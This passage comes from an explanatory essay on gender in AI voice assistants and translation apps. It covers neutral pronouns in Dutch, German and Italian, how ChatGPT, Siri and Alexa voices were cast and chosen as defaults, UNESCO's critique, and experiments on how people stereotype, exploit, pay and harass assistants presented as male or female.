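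Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem showed people a 90-second clip with one of these three pronouns in the subtitles. They also asked 77 participants how acceptable each pronoun was for a non-binary person in general. *Die* and *hen* both scored clearly higher than the plural, and the small difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Earlier research had found the plural acceptable in Dutch for people in general, so a pronoun that suits an unknown person can still be a poor choice for Cal.

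The ratings of the clip itself were less clear, because the differences could be due to chance. On a five-point scale, viewers gave *die* 4.4 for how well it represented Cal, *hen* 3.8 and the plural 3.6. Only 46 people remained in this analysis, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't remember which Dutch pronoun they had seen. Of the viewers who saw *hen*, 23 of 24 remembered it, compared with 13 of 19 for *die*. Some of those excluded may have found *die* too natural to notice, in which case the ratings would understate how well it works.

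### Objections to neutral and new forms

For pronouns, the evidence so far doesn't support the common criticism that such forms make a text hard to read. Viewers of the Dutch clip largely agreed that the words for Cal hadn't affected their understanding, with scores from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. Daems and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Decock and colleagues in which neither *die* nor *hen* made Dutch newspaper articles harder to understand. New endings have had less testing, but Lardelli cites a study in which inclusive endings affected neither the speed nor the success of people taking a referee's exam.

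The objection that readers dislike gender-neutral wording has better support. Readers of the newspaper articles found *hen* awkward as a subject and liked the text less, but adding a sentence explaining that the person was non-binary and used that pronoun removed most of the problem. An app could suggest such a sentence, but a subtitle has no room for it. In the subtitle study, men and people over 35 gave lower ratings, though attitudes to inclusive language predicted the scores better than age or gender did. Most participants came from the researchers' own networks and 27 of the 77 were queer, so the general public would probably be less welcoming.

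The strength of the grammatical objection depends on the language and the technique. In German, translators can add *\*in* to most nouns for people, although the articles are awkward (*der\*die*). Italian is harder. The ə works for *ragazzo* and *ragazza*, but "writer" is *scrittore* or *scrittrice*, so a translator has to build the new form on one of the two. Using *lə* for both "them" and "to them" would also blur the Italian distinction between direct and indirect objects. These problems don't apply to rewording, whose main drawbacks are added length and sometimes lost precision.

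Lardelli describes inclusive language as fairly well established in public institutions in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, while Italian institutions and many academics strongly resist the star and the ə. However, the German state of Bavaria barred its schools and public authorities from using the gender star and similar characters in April 2024. A translation app that inserted stars by default could therefore lead a Bavarian teacher to break the rule, although the teacher could still write *Lehrkräfte* ("teaching staff").

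When a text is about people of unknown gender, rewording avoids most of these objections, so it is the better default. But an app should still use *dey* for a non-binary user who has asked for it, because replacing it with *sie* gets that user's stated pronoun wrong.

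## How assistants get their voices and their default voice

A translator can often reword a sentence to avoid specifying gender, but this is harder to do with a spoken voice because listeners tend to hear even a synthetic voice as male or female. Before customers first hear an assistant, its maker has given it a character, hired an actor, built a synthetic voice, written a label for the menu and decided which voice plays first.

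### Name and personality

An assistant's name alone can suggest a gender. Microsoft named Cortana after a character in the *Halo* video games who appears as an unclothed woman, according to a 2019 New York Times article by Megan Specia that the NZ Herald republished. Specia describes Siri as a Norse name meaning "beautiful woman who leads you to victory". Amazon named Alexa after the ancient library of Alexandria, but Specia calls the assistant "unmistakably female". Google Assistant had a neutral name but a female default voice.

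Amazon now treats personality and voice as separate settings. In 2026, it gave Alexa+ four personality styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), each a different mix of five traits, including formality, directness and humour. Users can combine any style with any of the eight voices, so a masculine voice can be Sweet, though Android Authority reports that all the styles start with the same voice. Amazon's announcement still refers to Alexa as "her", although half of the voices are masculine.

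### Casting ChatGPT's first voices

According to OpenAI's published account, it worked with independent casting directors and producers in early 2023 to draw up criteria for ChatGPT's first five voices. They looked for actors who came from diverse backgrounds or could speak several languages, and for voices that were warm, approachable, charismatic, "timeless" and easy to listen to. The published criteria don't mention gender.

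The call for actors to voice ChatGPT went out on May 10, 2023, and more than 400 people applied in under a week. Each recorded a script of ChatGPT answers on subjects such as mindfulness and travel plans. The casting team picked 14 actors, narrowed the list further and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team made the final choice. The five voices, named Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky, launched on September 25.

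The flier for the casting call asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old, according to The Washington Post, which saw the flier and is quoted in Siegler's *'Sky' Speaks!*.

OpenAI may have considered gender even though these criteria don't mention it. It presents its list as a selection of the characteristics it wanted, and people choosing five voices for a worldwide product would almost certainly notice if all five sounded like men. The age range is more clearly a deliberate choice, since it ruled out anyone who sounded old.

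OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice on May 19, 2024, less than eight months after releasing it. When the company introduced its GPT-4o model that month, many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in the film *Her*. OpenAI had asked Johansson in September 2023 to provide a sixth voice, and she had declined. Fortune's *OpenAI says chatbot voice is not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that the voice belonged to another actress, who was using her natural speaking voice.

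The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices. In *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, The Washington Post reports that the actress behind Sky sounded identical to it in short recordings the newspaper heard from her first voice test. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to the actress. The agent also said the name Sky was meant to suggest a cool, airy and pleasant sound. OpenAI's voice names therefore serve partly as descriptions of the character users can expect.

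### From recordings to a synthetic voice

ChatGPT's original voice feature used separate models to transcribe the user's speech, write an answer and read it aloud. Only the last model determined the voice, so a user who switched voices, such as from Cove to Juniper, would still get the same kind of answer.

The next version, Advanced Voice, used a single model to process and generate the audio. Its successor, presented in July in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), determines many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. A model that produces sound directly could in principle imitate almost anyone, so OpenAI limits it to predefined voices and has added safeguards against copying a real person.

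OpenAI "remastered" its nine main voices for the new system. They still include Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper, four of the five names from 2023, after two changes of technology. The actors did further work for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says it will keep paying them for as long as it uses their voices. A casting decision can therefore shape a product long after the recording sessions. It can also affect a very large audience, since more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, although that figure includes those who only dictate text.

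Siri's voices also start as recordings of actors. AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5* explains that Apple combines these recordings with neural text-to-speech, which uses a neural network to make the speech sound more natural. Apple introduced this method for Siri in iOS 13, its 2019 iPhone software.

### One assistant, different defaults

Siri came to the iPhone in 2011. Before 2021, Apple chose Siri's default voice for each country. Americans got a higher-pitched, "female" voice and Britons a lower, "male" one, according to The Independent's *Apple stop using 'female' or 'male' voice by default*. To change the voice, users had to find the setting and choose an accent, then "male" or "female".

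Some criticism of assistants overlooked this difference. For example, MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* described Siri and Amazon's Echo speakers in 2019 as sounding female by default. Siri's default voice was female in the United States but not in Britain.

It is unclear why Apple chose differently for the two countries. Gruber (2021), who writes about Apple on the blog Daring Fireball, had a hunch that the company picked whichever voice sounded best in each country. He offers no documents to support this, but it would explain both defaults, while a belief that customers prefer female voices would explain only the American one.

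Android Central's *Amazon's Alexa finally gets its first male voice option* reports that Amazon offered only a feminine-sounding voice for Alexa as standard for nearly seven years. During that time, the main alternative was to buy a celebrity voice. Samuel L. Jackson's was the best-selling digital purchase on Amazon's US site on the day it launched, according to Amazon's *Alexa, introduce me to Melissa and Shaq*.

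### UNESCO's report

In 2019, UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report it produced with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that encourages women and girls to work in technology. The title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. UNESCO's announcement described the great majority of assistants as female in name, voice and personality.

In its report, UNESCO objected mainly to pairing a female voice with a servile role. A female-voiced assistant that is always available and eager to please suggests that women should be too, and UNESCO feared that people would come to expect the same of real women.

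According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO attributed the industry's choices to a lack of women in the technical teams that build assistants. Women made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers at the time.

Those numbers don't explain much about voices, because they cover whole professions and don't show who chose the voice of any product. Apple gave Britons a male default and Americans a female one, although presumably much the same staff worked on both. At OpenAI, outside casting directors drew up the shortlist. It is easier to accept the more modest argument that Allison Gardner, a co-founder of Women Leading in AI, made to Specia: teams without enough diversity miss obvious problems because they don't recognise their own biases. Such a team might choose a default voice without asking whether the choice needed a reason.

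SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality* lists three of the report's recommendations, which are that companies stop making assistants female by default, find out whether a neutral "machine gender" voice is feasible, and program assistants to discourage gendered insults. Apple and Google declined to comment to the Times, and Amazon did not immediately respond.

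### Apple's and Amazon's changes in 2021

Apple met the first of these demands two years later, when it released iOS 14.5 on April 26, 2021. Apple (2021) announced that Siri no longer had a default voice and that people would choose one when they first set up a device. It described the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion and did not mention UNESCO, so it is unclear whether the report influenced the decision.

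Apple's announcement of the change names no country, while The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* describes it as a change for American English. Either way, Americans setting up a new iPhone now had to choose a Siri voice.

Apple also added two voices to the American menu and replaced the labels "male" and "female" with "Voice 1" to "Voice 4". Apple told Gruber that the order was the same on every device and deliberately mixed old voices with new ones. Voices 1 and 4 were the old ones, and AppleInsider identifies Voice 4 as the familiar American Siri. This former default had moved to the bottom of the list, where a hurried user was less likely to pick it.

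Because the question appears during setup, mainly people with new devices see it. Someone who updated an old iPhone could easily have kept the voice Apple chose years earlier.

According to The Conversation's article, the change probably didn't mean much. It cites the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who argue that companies developed voice assistants to do "wifework", the domestic duties that traditionally fell to wives. A new voice doesn't change those duties. But UNESCO had objected to giving assistants in that role a female voice by default, and letting users choose at setup does weaken the link between women and the role for everyone who picks a different voice.

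Amazon made a smaller change in July 2021, when it let US customers ask Alexa to "change your voice" and switch between what it called the "original" voice and a "new" one. Amazon's announcement didn't specify a gender for either voice, though Android Central described the new one as male. Customers who didn't use the command kept the original. In February 2023, Amazon introduced what it called a "masculine sounding" voice in India, in English and Hindi.

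### Do customers prefer female voices?

Companies say they are serving a market that trusts and prefers female voices, according to National Geographic. Specia reports that they cite studies in which consumers preferred female voices to male ones. Gendered Innovations, a project at Stanford University, says companies give this justification especially for assistants that provide support.

Specia's article mentions research in which people liked a male voice for authoritative statements and a female voice for help. If that finding holds, the preference depends on the role, and a company that follows it gives the helper a woman's voice because customers expect helpers to be women. This may be good business, but it doesn't address UNESCO's complaint, which was about that expectation.

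Even a strong customer preference for one voice wouldn't justify offering only that voice, or choosing for people without asking. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers prefer a feminine voice. A company that offers only that voice disappoints the other 40. If it adds a masculine voice but keeps the feminine default, it still disappoints those among the 40 who never change the setting. Asking during setup takes each customer a few seconds and lets all 100 have the voice they want.

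Users' behavior gives only weak support to the idea that gender drives their choices. In Bilal and Barfield's small survey, most users said the voice's gender had not affected whether they switched. Sales of Samuel L. Jackson's voice show that many customers would pay for a male voice, although they were also paying for a film star and jokes.

Familiarity may matter more than gender. In *I just want to hear the old Alexa*, Rossman (2026) writes that everyone he had spoken to noticed the new default voice of Alexa+, and that most of them wanted the old one back. He found the new voice faster and perkier than the original. Amazon labels both voices feminine. If the same people had compared the old voice with a new masculine one, their complaints might have looked like a preference for women's voices. Any survey of people who have used a female-sounding assistant for years has this problem.

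Siri's setup screen avoids part of this problem because every new user has to choose a voice and no option carries a gender label. Figures on which voices people pick during setup would be much better evidence than a survey that asks about "male" and "female" voices in general. They would still need careful interpretation, since some buyers would look for the voice they had on their last phone.

### Clarity and the cost of a second voice

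Apple's old default voice in Britain was male, which is hard to reconcile with another defense of female voices, that they are easier to understand. Apple would have had little reason to give every new British user a male voice if it had been noticeably harder to follow.

Differences between individual voices, including how fast they speak, can easily matter more than gender. Rossman finds the new Alexa harder to understand than the old one because it speaks faster, and his remedy is to choose the older feminine voice and ask it to slow down. Gruber's hunch is that Apple picked the best Siri voice it had in each country. That explanation is also based on quality, but it doesn't favour women, because the best voice could be a woman's in one country and a man's in another.

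Cost was once a more serious reason. Older speech synthesis joined short pieces of recorded speech, so each voice needed many hours in a studio and a lot of editing. This could explain why Alexa launched with one voice, but it is less convincing for later years, when Amazon was already selling a celebrity voice.

By 2023, a large company could easily afford to offer several voices. OpenAI, which had never offered a voice before, went from a casting call to a product with five voices in about four and a half months. It says it paid the actors above the top market rate, but five actors are a small expense for a company of its size. Today, a small developer can license a ready-made synthetic voice without hiring anyone.

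Cost can explain why a company has only one voice, but not why that voice is a woman's, because a man's would presumably cost about the same to record. One of the other reasons has to explain that choice.

Adding a second voice takes extra work in languages such as Hindi, where listeners expect an assistant's verbs to match the gender of its voice. The developer has to adapt the sentences as well as the sound. A language model can do much of this work, and Amazon did it, or something similar, before the current generation of models.

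### The menus in late 2026

The three assistants below all let users choose a voice, but their makers describe the voices differently, and only one still has a default voice that its maker labels with a gender.

| Assistant | Voices | How the menu describes them | What a new user hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nine main voices and 15 extra ones | A name, with a temperament for the main nine | On a phone, the voice the user picks |
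| Alexa+ | Four feminine and four masculine | Gender, number and a mood | "Feminine 1, upbeat" |
| Siri in iOS 27 | Several American and several British, plus other accents and languages | No gender labels | The voice the user picks at setup |

ChatGPT describes its voices only by personality. Sol is "Savvy and relaxed", Vale is "Bright and inquisitive", and Spruce is "Calm and affirming". A user who wants a voice of a particular gender has to listen to the samples. The web version seems to offer no choice of voice at first use, so people who start there presumably hear one that OpenAI has selected.

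The extra voices work with ChatGPT Live, the mode that runs on GPT-Live. There are two each for Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish, with names such as Aube and Rivage for French, and one for English, named Bubbie. OpenAI doesn't label any of them by gender, but *bubbie* is a Yiddish word for "grandmother", so the name still suggests one. Live will be the only mode after OpenAI retires the two older ones on December 11, 2026.

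Amazon, by contrast, called Alexa's voices "original" and "new" in 2021 and now puts their gender first. Rossman lists the feminine voices as upbeat, relaxed, inviting and grounded, and the masculine ones as friendly, warm, smooth and calm. The adjectives don't follow the usual stereotypes very closely, since "warm" describes a masculine voice and "grounded" a feminine one.

The original Alexa voice is still available as "Feminine 2, relaxed", in what Amazon describes as an enhanced version. Its move to second place shows that a default can affect existing customers as well as new ones. Rossman describes the new voice as the first thing people notice after they switch to Alexa+. Amazon could have asked them then which voice they wanted, even on an Echo speaker without a screen. When a user says "change your voice", Alexa already plays another voice and asks whether to keep it or try the next,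 according to AARP's instructions.

Amazon's labels are more convenient than Apple's or OpenAI's for someone who knows what they want. Gruber complained in 2021 that numbers made Siri's voices harder to remember, but he pointed out that a menu without "male" and "female" leaves room for a voice that is neither. Amazon's current menu lists every voice under one gender or the other, so it would need a new category for the "machine gender" that UNESCO proposed.

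Siri's menu in iOS 27 is divided into "Variations", for differences such as accent, and "Voices", for the individual voices. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* counted seven American voices and four British ones in a test version during the summer. Siri AI, the new version of the assistant, also lets users adjust speed ("Pace") and emphasis ("Expressivity"), though currently only for American and British voices.

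The controls also need recent hardware. Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice* lists the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air, along with iPads that have at least an M4 chip and 12GB of memory. The adjustments run on the device, so older models lack them. Neither control sets the voice's gender. A user can make a voice livelier or slower but still has to pick it from the list, and can't mix two voices to get something in between.

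### Languages with one voice

Voice assistants offer the most voices in English. In other languages, they have often offered fewer or added a choice of voice later, as Alexa did in India.

Apple's figures from 2021 show how uneven this could be. AppleInsider reported that Siri had 38 neural voices across 21 languages. Two voices for each language would have required 42, so at least four of the languages had only one. The true number was probably higher, because some languages had more than two. (Siri may also have had older, less natural voices in the languages with a single neural one, so its users were not necessarily without any choice.)

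When an assistant has only one voice in a language, users have no alternative to the default. Asking them to choose a voice at setup or removing the gender label doesn't help. To give them a choice, the company has to record another voice or use a model that can speak the language in a voice it already has.

ChatGPT takes the second route to some extent. Its newest model can speak many languages, but OpenAI warns that in some of them it may have a foreign accent or lack fluency. A user of one of those languages may therefore have several voices to choose from, but none that sounds native. The seven languages and regional varieties with dedicated voices have two each, so their users don't all have to use the same one.

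In Hindi, though, even a voice with no gender label will soon indicate a gender through its verbs. OpenAI's menu lists its two Hindi voices, Leher and Neer, only by name, but the verb in "I can help" must be masculine or feminine, unless the model rewords the sentence.

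## How people treat assistants presented as male or female

UNESCO's objection to female default voices combines three claims: that people apply gender stereotypes to machines, that they treat machines presented as female worse than those presented as male, and that this changes how they treat women. Each claim could be true without the next. Someone might think a female voice sounds warmer than a male one but be equally polite to both, and someone who swears at Alexa might not speak to women that way.

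### Do people stereotype machines?

*Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997), by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green, reports the classic experiment. Forty people each used three computers in turn. The first taught them about technology and about love and relationships, in a man's or a woman's voice. The second tested them on what they had learned. The third, also in a man's or a woman's voice, praised the first computer's teaching. The words were the same in either voice.

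Participants thought the female-voiced computer was better than the male-voiced one at teaching about love and relationships, and worse at teaching about technology. They rated the teaching computer more highly when a male voice praised it than when a female voice did. They also found a female-voiced assessor less friendly than a male-voiced one that gave the same assessment.

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), a review of their experiments, Nass and Moon report that participants who had stereotyped computers by the gender of their voices later said that the voice made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ridiculous. So users who say that an assistant's gender doesn't matter to them, as most did in the small survey about switching voices, may be sincere but wrong.

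Forty people is a small sample for an experiment that divides them into groups that hear different voices. Recorded voices also differ in pace, accent and warmth, so a preference for one man's voice can look like a preference for men's voices.

*Female by Default?* (2021), a larger experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, found a more limited effect. Its 234 participants listened to assistants with higher- or lower-pitched women's and men's voices, plus one voice designed to be ambiguous in gender. They attributed some stereotypical traits to the voices, but didn't trust the ambiguous voice significantly more or less than the gendered ones.

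A name alone may have even less effect. In *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023), 637 people played a search game with a virtual assistant called Jennifer, one called Charles or one with no name. The assistant succeeded in 80% of its searches for some people and 60% for others. People who had the better assistant rated it about 0.7 points higher for helpfulness and competence on a seven-point scale. The name made no significant difference, although participants thought of Jennifer as female and Charles as male.

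The user's own gender can matter too. In *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024) studied people who negotiated with a software agent that either looked like a man or had no body. Women were less satisfied with their result when the agent looked like a man than when it had no body, while men were more satisfied. Hale and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible. The comparison also doesn't show how people would treat an agent that looked like a woman.

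People stereotype machines by gender, but not consistently. They seem to do so more readily when they hear a voice discuss a topic associated with one gender than when they see a name on a screen.

### Cooperation and exploitation

Stereotypes don't necessarily lead to worse treatment. In *AI’s assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play a Prisoner's Dilemma to see how they behave when money is at stake. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). If both cooperate, each gets 70 points, and if both defect, each gets 30. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets the lowest possible score. Participants earned an average bonus of £3.91 from their points.

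After two practice rounds, each participant played once with each of eight partners, in random order. An icon and a line of text labelled the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The experiment used no voices. A program stood in for all eight partners and picked their moves at random, so any difference in how people treated them came from the labels.

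Participants also predicted each partner's move, which shows whether they defected to protect themselves from a partner they expected to defect or to exploit one they expected to cooperate.

| Partner's label | Cooperated with humans | Cooperated with AI | Defections that were exploitation (humans and AI together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% |
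| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% |

Across human and AI partners combined, participants cooperated with 58.6% of female-labelled partners and 39.7% of male-labelled ones. But nearly half of their defections against female-labelled partners were exploitative, compared with less than a fifth of those against male-labelled partners.

The figures suggest that participants exploited female-labelled partners more often because they expected more of them to cooperate, not because they held them in contempt. Combining the percentages shows that participants expected about 73 of every 100 female-labelled partners to cooperate and exploited 20 of them, while they expected about 40 of every 100 male-labelled partners to cooperate and exploited 11. In both cases, they exploited about 28% of the partners they expected to cooperate.

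Participants' expectation that female-labelled partners would cooperate more than male-labelled ones was a stereotype, or at least a large exaggeration. They predicted a gap of 33 percentage points, but the women in the experiment cooperated in about 52% of rounds and the men in about 45%, a gap of 7 points. Bazazi and colleagues still call the expectation justified because women tend to cooperate more.

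The study's main conclusion is that people carry their gender biases over from humans to AI. The pattern across the four labels did not differ significantly between human and AI partners, which fits that conclusion but doesn't prove that the patterns are identical. When each label was tested separately, the difference was significant only for female partners. People cooperated less with the female AI (55.0%) than with the female human (62.2%). That result (p = 0.038) is one of four such comparisons, so it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

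Participants exploited about 21% of AI partners and 15% of human ones. Exploitation was more common against partners that were AI and against those presented as female, and it made up a larger share of defections against "female" AI than against any other partner. According to the paper's summary, people distrusted "male" AI more than "male" humans, but according to its results section, defecting out of distrust was most common against "male" humans.

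Seeing eight gender labels in a row may have made participants think about gender more than they would when talking to an assistant. The researchers also told them that each bot had to "identify" with a gender after its training, which is an odd idea and not how any commercial assistant gets its voice. Participants had only one round with each partner, so they had no chance to learn that the label meant nothing.

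### Paying an AI colleague

*AI Gender Bias* (Bhutia, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study, reported in October 2026, in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with a text chatbot, a desk robot and humanlike AI agents that looked male or female. They then received money to divide between themselves and the assistants. Participants gave the male-presenting agent 10.25% more than the female-presenting one, although both used the same underlying technology.

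InternetUA's *Науковці викрили віртуальний сексизм* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that links to the paper in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, says the agents were named Johan and Johanna and the money was real. Participants who paid Johan more therefore kept less for themselves, which makes this a more serious measure than a rating on a scale. For every €10 Johanna got, Johan got about €11.03. Johanna therefore got 9.3% less than Johan, slightly below the 10% in the headline of Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026).

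Participants said they did not care about the assistant's gender and that they preferred AI that was clearly not human, but they paid the humanlike and male-presenting agents more. In the experiments by Nass and colleagues, people's behavior also conflicted with what they said.

If Johan and Johanna were the only humanlike characters, the result partly reflects how those two were designed. One could have had a more convincing face or smoother movements. Participants did find Johan more humanlike than Johanna, whereas earlier research that Bazazi and colleagues cite found that female bots seem more human than male ones. Testing several male and several female characters would show whether gender or design caused the pay gap. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes a very similar set-up, possibly from the same project, in which white-collar workers in Switzerland met a text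 agent, a talking desk robot and a humanlike agent called Johanna.

### When the machine disappoints

People may respond differently to an assistant that judges them than to one that helps them. For *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put 556 US adults into online teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. Each team had a manager, shown with a picture and described as human or AI and as male, female or of no stated gender. The manager supposedly chose the best player, who got an extra 50 pence, but there was no manager and the choice was random.

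Before the game, participants rated different kinds of managers at around 7 out of 10 for trustworthiness, competence and fairness, with only small differences by gender. Afterwards, winners generally rated their manager higher than before, and losers rated theirs lower. Winners rated male managers higher than female ones, and female human managers lowest. Losers' ratings fell most for female AI managers. The differences between managers in losers' ratings were statistically significant among male participants.

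People rated male and female managers about equally until a manager passed them over. This suggests that a test can miss a bias if it only asks for first impressions.

But the groups were small. Each of the six kinds of manager had about 93 participants, of whom roughly 31 won an award, about 15 men and 15 women. The main statistical model is also hard to interpret because it compares everyone with the people who won an award from a male human manager. The drop for people passed over by a female AI manager therefore combines the effect of losing with the effect of the manager.

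Losers of both sexes rated AI managers with no stated gender significantly lower than the comparison group did on every measure. The same was true of female managers. Cui and Yasseri recommend exploring gender-neutral designs, but their results give little reason to expect that leaving out the gender would protect an AI manager from resentment.

*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) examined how 40 people reacted when a voice assistant that sounded feminine, masculine or ambiguous made a mistake and then either apologised or offered compensation. Men preferred an apologetic feminine voice to an apologetic masculine one. They also interrupted the assistant more than women did, whatever its voice.

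The men preferred the feminine voice, so they did not directly treat it worse. But the voice they preferred was apologizing, which fits UNESCO's complaint about servility.

In experiments so far, people cooperate more with machines presented as female but pay them less and, in one study, judged them more harshly after bad news. The treatment seems to depend on the machine's role. The stereotype that women are helpful and cooperative benefits a machine acting as a teammate or assistant, but it can also lower the price people put on the machine's work, and it is a disadvantage for a machine acting as a boss.

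### Where the harassment figures come from

Harassment is the most direct form of bad treatment, and articles about it often report that 18% of conversations with female chatbots turn to sex, compared with 10% for male chatbots and 2% for those with no gender. These figures come from Sheryl Brahnam and Antonella De Angeli, who analysed logs of what people typed to chatbots with different personas. In *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (2012), they concluded that female agents attracted more sexual attention and more swearing.

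The usual retelling leaves out that the male chatbot's share is five times that of the genderless one. The female chatbot's share is 16 percentage points higher than the genderless one's, and the male chatbot's is halfway between them. Half of the gap therefore comes with giving the chatbot any human gender, and the other half with making that gender female.

Researchers can't use logs of this kind to fully separate the effect of the persona from the effect of who chooses it. Someone looking for a sexual conversation may pick a female chatbot, which would raise the share of sexual talk with female chatbots even if nobody changed their behaviour because of the chatbot's gender. Sexual talk also isn't always harassment. Some users flirt with what they know is a program, some test what it will answer, and some try to be as degrading as possible. The chatbots in these logs were also far simpler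 than today's, so the percentages are poor estimates for ChatGPT or Alexa.

Bradesco, one of Brazil's largest banks, has a virtual assistant called BIA, which has a female persona. In 2021, the bank announced that BIA had received about 95,000 abusive or sexually harassing messages during 2020. It published the figure as part of a campaign in which it replaced BIA's mild replies with firmer ones, telling users that such language was unacceptable, whether directed at BIA or anyone else.

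The count shows that abuse was common enough for the bank to need a policy, but it doesn't show that BIA's gender caused any of it.

It is hard to judge how common these messages were without knowing how many BIA received in total that year. Using invented totals, 95,000 would be about one in a thousand if BIA received 100 million messages, and nearly one in ten if it received one million. The number of senders also matters, because the 95,000 messages could have come from 95,000 customers who each sent one or from 1,000 who each sent 95.

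There was also no male version of BIA for comparison. Customers swear at banks because of fees, blocked cards and menus that fail to recognize their requests, and a male bot would have received some of that abuse too. Bad service doesn't explain sexual messages as well, but the total combines them with other abuse. The total also depends on what the bank's software or staff counted as abuse. A list of insults used mainly against women would detect more abuse of a female bot than of a male one, even if users were equally hostile to both.

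A bank could settle the question fairly easily by randomly giving new customers the same assistant under a female, male or neutral name, then comparing the share in each group who send at least one abusive message. Suppose 10,000 customers get each name, and 200 abuse the female version and 100 the male one. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 17, so a difference of 100 would be convincing. Random assignment would also avoid a problem with the chatbot logs, where users choose the persona themselves.

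### Does it change how people treat women?

The most serious claim is that habits learned with a machine carry over to people. If it is false, rudeness to a female-sounding assistant harms only those who overhear it. Bazazi and colleagues write that discriminating against gendered AI could foster harmful habits and worsen existing discrimination, but neither their experiment nor Cui and Yasseri's measured how participants later treated a person.

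Yang and colleagues tested whether a virtual assistant named Jennifer lowered people's opinion of women when it performed poorly. In each of ten rounds, participants could search for the best card themselves, at a cost, or let the virtual assistant do it for free. They then had to pick one of four human assistants, Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas or Richard, for another ten rounds. Participants knew that all four were equally good, so only the names distinguished them. If a poor Jennifer had lowered their opinion of women, fewer participants should have picked Mary or Elizabeth.

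The assistant's name did not significantly affect how many people chose a woman. After a poor assistant, 63.1% did so if it was called Jennifer, 63.3% if it had no name and 69.6% if it was called Charles. There was no significant effect after a good assistant either.

When Yang and colleagues looked at men and women separately, they found one effect, which worked against men. Among women who had used a poorly performing assistant named Charles, 73.1% chose a female human, compared with 52.5% after a poor Jennifer and 43.6% after a poor nameless assistant. Men's choices showed no significant effect. The women's result comes from one of several comparisons and covers only 126 people, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

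The lack of an overall effect also offers only limited reassurance. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the result for the poorly performing Jennifer is compatible with a change of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction. Choosing a helper for a game is also very different from interrupting a colleague or harassing a stranger, so the result may not apply to those behaviours.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 660 people, seemed to find a much stronger carry-over. Participants played with both a good and a poor version of the same assistant, in random order, then took a test of how quickly they linked women or men with pleasant words. Those who played with the good version of Jennifer first were 46 percentage points more likely to associate women with pleasant words than those who played with the poor version first. With Charles, the effect was about the same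 size in favour of men.

These effects are implausibly large for a few minutes with a named program, especially since everyone had used both versions by the time of the test. People who used the good version of the nameless assistant first also shifted towards women by 42 points. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to female assistants, but participants didn't generally see the nameless one as female. The test also measured quick associations between words rather than behaviour, and the effect largely disappeared when people later had to choose between real helpers.

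The same experiment suggests that people who prefer a female machine may not prefer a woman in the same job. When the virtual assistant performed poorly, people handed the search to Jennifer more often than to Charles (62.4% of rounds against 57.7%). When human assistants performed just as poorly, people chose Charles more often (61.7% against 53.9%). The difference for virtual assistants is uncertain, because it is no longer significant for the whole group once the analysis accounts for each person making many choices.

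Whether everyday use of a feminine or masculine assistant changes how people treat men and women remains largely untested, because these experiments lasted minutes and used names instead of voices. People use an assistant for years, and some of them are children who learn to give it orders before they can read. A proper test would randomly assign households a feminine or masculine voice, wait several months, and then observe how their members treat men and women in a setting that seems unrelated. Until someone does this, the worry that female assistants make people treat women worse is reasonable but has little evidence for or against it.

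### Voices between male and female

Designers have made several voices meant to sound like neither a man nor a woman. An obvious first step is to choose a pitch between typical male and female pitches. Men's speaking voices average roughly 120 hertz (vibrations per second) and women's roughly 200. People hear pitch in ratios, so the midpoint is the square root of 120 × 200, or about 155 hertz.

But pitch alone doesn't determine whether a voice sounds male or female. The throat and mouth also strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, which depend on the speaker's size. In a simple model that treats the vocal tract as a tube closed at one end, the lowest formant equals the speed of sound divided by four times the tube's length. If sound travels at 350 metres per second, that formant is 500 hertz for a 17.5 cm tract, typical of a man, and about 600 hertz for a 14.5 cm tract, typical of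 a woman. If software raises a man's pitch to 155 hertz but leaves the formants alone, many listeners will hear a man with a high voice.

Designers therefore adjust both, or start with a speaker whose voice is already in the middle. Modern speech synthesisers can also represent each speaker as a list of numbers, so a developer can blend the numbers for a man and a woman to get a new voice. Even then, listeners also take cues from intonation and word choice.

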